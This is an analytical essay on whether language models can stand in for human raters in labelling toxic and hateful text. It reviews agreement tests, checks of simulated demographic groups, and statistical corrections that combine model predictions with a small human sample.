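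In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coders over models. They compared 13 models with three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers on text classification tasks from 14 political science studies, giving everyone the same written instructions. All but one older model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and more often than the crowd workers did. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts that divided the students.

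That is good evidence that models can replace coders who apply a fixed definition, but much weaker evidence that they can replace a diverse pool. The three students wrote the paper, and all had trained in political science. Agreement rose when they clarified an ambiguous definition. A platform could also make its raters agree more by defining toxicity in detail, but it would then learn less about what different groups find toxic.

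### What the people replaced would lose

Agnew and colleagues distinguish practical problems, which better models might solve, from conflicts with the purpose of human participation. One practical problem is that a model reflects public opinion as it was when the model was trained. A model trained before 2018 couldn't have predicted how social media users' concerns about privacy changed that year. Developers can reduce this problem by releasing new models often or supplying recent text, but somebody still has to find out that opinion has changed.

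The deeper objection is that replacing human raters with a model takes power from them and gives the developer control. People who label data can withhold their answers, stop work, complain, or report abuses to a regulator or journalist, and they lose these powers when a model replaces them. Simulation also raises a problem of consent, because a woman who keeps her opinion out of the dataset by refusing to rate abusive comments can't stop a developer from simulating women's ratings.

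Nobody is accountable for a simulated view either. A researcher can ask a Muslim rater why they called a comment harmless, and the rater can explain or reconsider. When a model given a Muslim profile produces the same label, that label comes from a prompt and a model that the developer chose. The developer could cite it as evidence that Muslims don't mind the comment, even if no Muslim holds that view.

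One reply is that most paid raters have little power to lose. For example, the Americans who rated comments for Kumar and colleagues had no say in how their ratings would be used. Agnew and colleagues themselves criticise projects that are described as participatory but give people no real influence. Replacing an anonymous crowd worker therefore takes away less power than replacing a community panel that helps to write the rules. Still, raters' lack of influence is as much a reason to give them more of it as a reason to replace them.

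Another reply is that some people would happily leave the work to a model, particularly if it involves reading slurs about themselves. Agnew and colleagues accept that this may be true, but argue that developers should ask the people concerned. A group could also approve the profiles used to simulate it, inspect the results and demand corrections. That would restore some of its influence, but only through the people who review the simulation.

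These objections matter less when a platform uses simulated ratings to choose which comments its moderators read first, because people still make the decisions. They matter more when the platform uses the ratings to show that a minority accepts its rules, because it is then treating its own prediction as the group's consent.

### Comparing a model with one more rater

Calderon and colleagues developed the alternative annotator test to decide when a model can acceptably replace another human rater. It requires at least three raters and about 50 to 100 texts. Researchers leave out one rater at a time and check whether the model or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters on each text, counting a tie for both.

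Because human ratings cost more, the researchers lower the score the model must beat by 10 percentage points when the raters are crowd workers, 15 for trained raters and 20 for experts. For example, if a crowd worker does at least as well as the model on 80% of texts, the model must do at least as well as the worker on significantly more than 70%. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the raters.

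On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 or earlier passed with some form of prompt. None of the datasets concerned hate speech.

The test rewards agreement with the majority, a serious limitation when the pool is diverse. Suppose one rater calls a comment offensive, while three others and the model call it harmless. When the researchers leave out the dissenter, the model agrees with all three remaining raters and the dissenter agrees with none, so the model wins. When they leave out one of the others, the model and that rater both agree with two of the remaining three, so they tie. Calderon and colleagues proved that, for tasks with discrete labels, a model that always predicts the majority vote gets the best possible score, so a model can get that score without ever reporting a harm that only a minority noticed.

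One proposed change to the test is to give extra weight to texts that a single rater flags, or to raters who are more sensitive or belong to minority groups. This could make the test suitable for hate speech, but the result would depend on weights the researcher chose.

### Repeating the test for each group

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version for datasets in which different people rate different texts. They repeatedly draw a sample of texts and three human ratings for each, replace one rating with the model's, and compare agreement before and after. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

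The model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. On DICES-350, human agreement was only 0.20, so disagreement was 0.80 and could rise by at most 0.08. A panel that includes the model therefore needs an agreement reliably above 0.12.

With the best prompt for each model, four of the 11 text models passed the test on DICES-350: two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra), Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. Omar and colleagues then repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma passed in all 13. The other three failed for Latinx raters, a problem that did not show up when the whole pool was tested together.

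The three failures are less independent than they appear, because the same Latinx raters labelled all the conversations. Other Latinx raters might have given a different result. The models also gave only one label per conversation, so the group tests show whether that one label suits every group. To test simulated raters, a researcher would name each group in the prompt and compare the resulting labels with that group's ratings.

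None of the models passed on Measuring Hate Speech. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. In 49 of those 71, agreement rose when the model's rating replaced a human's. Omar and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model may be better than another human rater. That makes sense if the raters are all looking for one correct label, but if the purpose is to record different opinions, higher agreement may mean that some of those opinions have been lost. The researchers therefore also propose a stricter version of the test, which a model fails if it raises agreement too much, though they have tried it only on simulated data.

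### Measuring models on the human scale

*Rating the Raters* examined how language models' ratings differ from people's, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't show. It used the statistical model behind Measuring Hate Speech. The researchers kept the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at the values estimated from human ratings, then estimated how strongly each of nine language models tended to avoid high ratings.

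All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person, so a pool made up of them would have no raters on the lenient side, where half of a human pool falls. The prompts named no groups, so the study doesn't show whether adding demographic profiles would restore the range. Among a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more reluctant to call comments hateful (a correlation of 0.52).

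The models' strictness also depended on the question. They were more likely than expected to say that a comment was hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. No single adjustment would correct both differences, whereas a constant difference in strictness would be easy to correct.

Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, also made four of the nine models significantly more reluctant to give hateful answers. The effect was largest for GPT-OSS 120B, for which a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers would fall to about 35%.

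The models ranked comments much as people did. When the researchers built a separate scale from the models' ratings alone, its hatefulness scores had a rank correlation of 0.92 with those on the human scale. A model may therefore be useful for comparing comments even if its ratings are too high or too low overall, provided that human ratings can correct for this.

### Checking a simulated group requires the group

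All these tests need human ratings. For example, Amin and colleagues could measure how well models estimated women's opinions only because about 55 women had rated each comment. The groups that developers most want to simulate have often provided too few ratings to check the simulation against.

Simulation can still be useful despite this circularity. A developer can collect a group's ratings for 100 comments and, if the model predicts them well, use it on thousands of similar comments. Omar and colleagues' test requires roughly three ratings per comment, or 300 in total, which would cost $15 at the five cents per rating that Kumar and colleagues paid. Finding enough members of a small group and persuading them to take part is likely to be harder than paying them.

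However, the result may not apply to new material. A model that predicts how gay readers react to insults on Reddit may fail on chatbot replies or on slang that appears a year later. Changing the model or the prompt also requires a new check. Repeated checks can heavily burden the members of a small group, who have to read much of the abuse that simulation was supposed to spare them.

*Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out a statistical framework for economists, similarly concludes that simulated research subjects "amplify, rather than fully replace" human ones. Researchers need some human responses to measure and correct the model's errors. Otherwise, they have to assume that it reproduces people's behaviour without error.

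### Correcting many simulated ratings with a few human ones

Statisticians have developed a method called prediction-powered inference. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that it builds on older survey methods that combine a small human sample with cheap predictions for many more cases.

Suppose that a platform wants to know how often members of a group would call its comments toxic. A model estimates the probability gᵢ for each of N comments. Members of the group rate a random sample of n comments, one person per comment, and yᵢ is 1 if the person calls the comment toxic and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

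m = (1/N) Σ gᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − gᵢ)

The first sum covers all the comments, and the second covers only those with a human rating. If the model's average is 40% but its estimates for the sampled comments average 10 percentage points above the human ratings, the corrected estimate is 30%.

When N is much larger than n, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction:

Var(m) ≈ Var(y − g) / n

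With human ratings alone, the variance is Var(y)/n. The model therefore saves human ratings only if y − g varies less than y does.

For example, suppose that nobody in the group objects to three eighths of a very large collection of comments, 40% object to half of them, and 80% object to the remaining eighth. Overall, 30% of the group's ratings would be "toxic", so a single rating has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If a model predicts the exact share for every comment, the difference between the human rating and the model's estimate has a variance of 0.14. Two thirds as many human ratings then give an equally precise estimate, because 0.14/200 equals 0.21/300.

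Even a perfect estimate of each comment's share can't save more than a third here. The remaining variance of 0.14 comes from disagreement among members of the group about the same comment. Less accurate models save less, and some make the estimate worse:

| Model's output for each comment | Variance of human minus model | Human ratings needed to match 300 used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Exact share who object | 0.140 | 200 |
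| Every share 20 points too high | 0.140 | 200 |
| Only the majority's answer, yes or no | 0.194 | 278 |
| Shares that vary as much but are unrelated to the group's views | 0.280 | 400 |

Correcting simulated ratings with a human sample removes any constant error. Naming a group often raises or lowers a model's ratings in general, and the correction would solve this problem if the shift were the same for every comment. It can't make up for a model's failure to predict which comments the group objects to.

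### How much the correction saves in practice

A researcher can limit the damage from a bad model by giving its predictions less weight. With the best weight and very many predictions, the fraction of human ratings still needed is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual human ratings. In the example, predicting the exact shares gives a ρ² of one third, so two thirds of the human ratings are still needed. If the predictions are unrelated to the ratings, the best weight is zero and the model doesn't reduce the number of human ratings needed.

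Xu and colleagues found correlations for Llama 3.3 70B's simulated ratings of 0.47 for offensiveness, 0.41 for toxicity and 0.20 for DICES. If these correlations held for the group in question, the savings would be about 22%, 17% and 4%, respectively.

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested corrections of this kind on 2,974 comments from Measuring Hate Speech. They estimated how much the rate of hate speech differed between platforms, with human labels for 300 of the comments. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3 32B. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

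| Method | Luna | Sonnet 5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.23 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| Direct correction, model's single label | 5.99 | 5.67 | 6.25 |
| Direct correction, model's probabilities | 5.78 | 4.84 | 5.62 |
| Learned correction, model's probabilities | 4.81 | 4.66 | 4.78 |
| Model's probabilities with no correction | 4.62 | 5.16 | 3.84 |

Direct correction, as in the formula for m, did worse than human labels alone in five of six cases. The learned version first used some of the human labels to fit a small statistical model relating the language model's probabilities to those labels. It reduced the error by 8% to 11%, about as much as adding 18% to 26% more human labels would. Keeping the language model's probabilities instead of only its top answer also helped in every comparison that used human labels.

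The uncorrected probabilities had lower errors than human labels alone, and for two of the models they did better than any correction. This can happen when predictions are abundant and their bias is small. But a researcher can't measure the bias without human labels, and adding predictions doesn't reduce it.

Wang and Li used the most common human label for each comment and didn't estimate the views of separate groups. Correcting a model's estimates for a particular group requires that group's own ratings. Suppose a model's estimates are five points too low for a majority that supplies 90% of the ratings and 20 points too high for a minority that supplies the rest. A correction based on all the ratings would raise every estimate by 2.5 points, leaving the minority's estimates 22.5 points too high.

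The saving for that minority also depends on how well the model predicts the minority's own ratings. If the correlation is 0.5 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority, the platform needs 25% fewer ratings from the majority but only 1% fewer from the minority. And with perhaps 15 human ratings from the minority, a researcher can't estimate the correlation well enough to know whether the model is helping. The method may therefore save the most ratings for the majority, whose ratings are the easiest to collect.

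Where human ratings are scarce, Nakamura and colleagues suggest having people review the texts that models rate differently. This could help find borderline comments, but it would miss comments that all the models rate as harmless but a small group of people finds offensive. A platform could have people review a larger share of the comments with differing ratings and a smaller random sample of the rest, then weight the human ratings to account for the uneven sampling.

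### Should the label depend on who the rater is?

Researchers disagree about whether a model's label should change when the prompt gives it a different identity. In *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) treat such changes as bias. They gave 17 models comments in Bangla, told each model that it was a hate speech annotator with a certain identity, and checked whether its label changed when they replaced, for example, "Female" with "Male".

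The dataset contains 5,000 comments and 21 identity categories, including religions and occupations. Switching the identity assigned to a model changed between 0.86% of its labels (Qwen 2.5 7B, female versus not female) and 31.45% (GPT-3.5 Turbo, journalist versus not journalist). To get the best score on the classification test, a model had to change no more than 5% of its labels, so the ideal by this standard is a model that gives the same label whichever identity it is assigned.

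A simulated rater that met this standard would be useless for studying group differences because it would give every group the same answer. But frequent label changes between groups don't show that a simulation is accurate. If most women and most men would choose different labels for 5% of comments, a good simulation should change its label for those same comments, but a model could change 5% of its labels and get every change wrong.

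Hasan and colleagues had three graduate students choose the correct labels by majority vote, and didn't compare the labels that men and women gave. Their results therefore show how sensitive the models were to a stated identity, but not whether any of the changes matched real differences. In one place, the paper also describes the identity categories as those of people mentioned in the comments, which makes the results harder to interpret. But few people would expect being a journalist to affect a third of someone's hate speech labels, so the highest figure probably reflects an unreliable model.

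The right standard depends on what the label is for. Moderators deciding whether a comment breaks a written rule against threats should reach the same answer whatever their sex or religion. But a platform that wants to know how many women feel threatened by the comment needs women's reactions, which may differ from men's.

A platform can estimate each group's reactions separately and still apply the same rule to every comment. For example, it might send a comment to a human moderator if it estimates that at least 40% of any group would find it threatening. The estimates should differ between groups where people's actual reactions do. Predicting those reactions doesn't settle whether 40% is the right threshold or which groups should count, and the people affected may reasonably want a say in both decisions.
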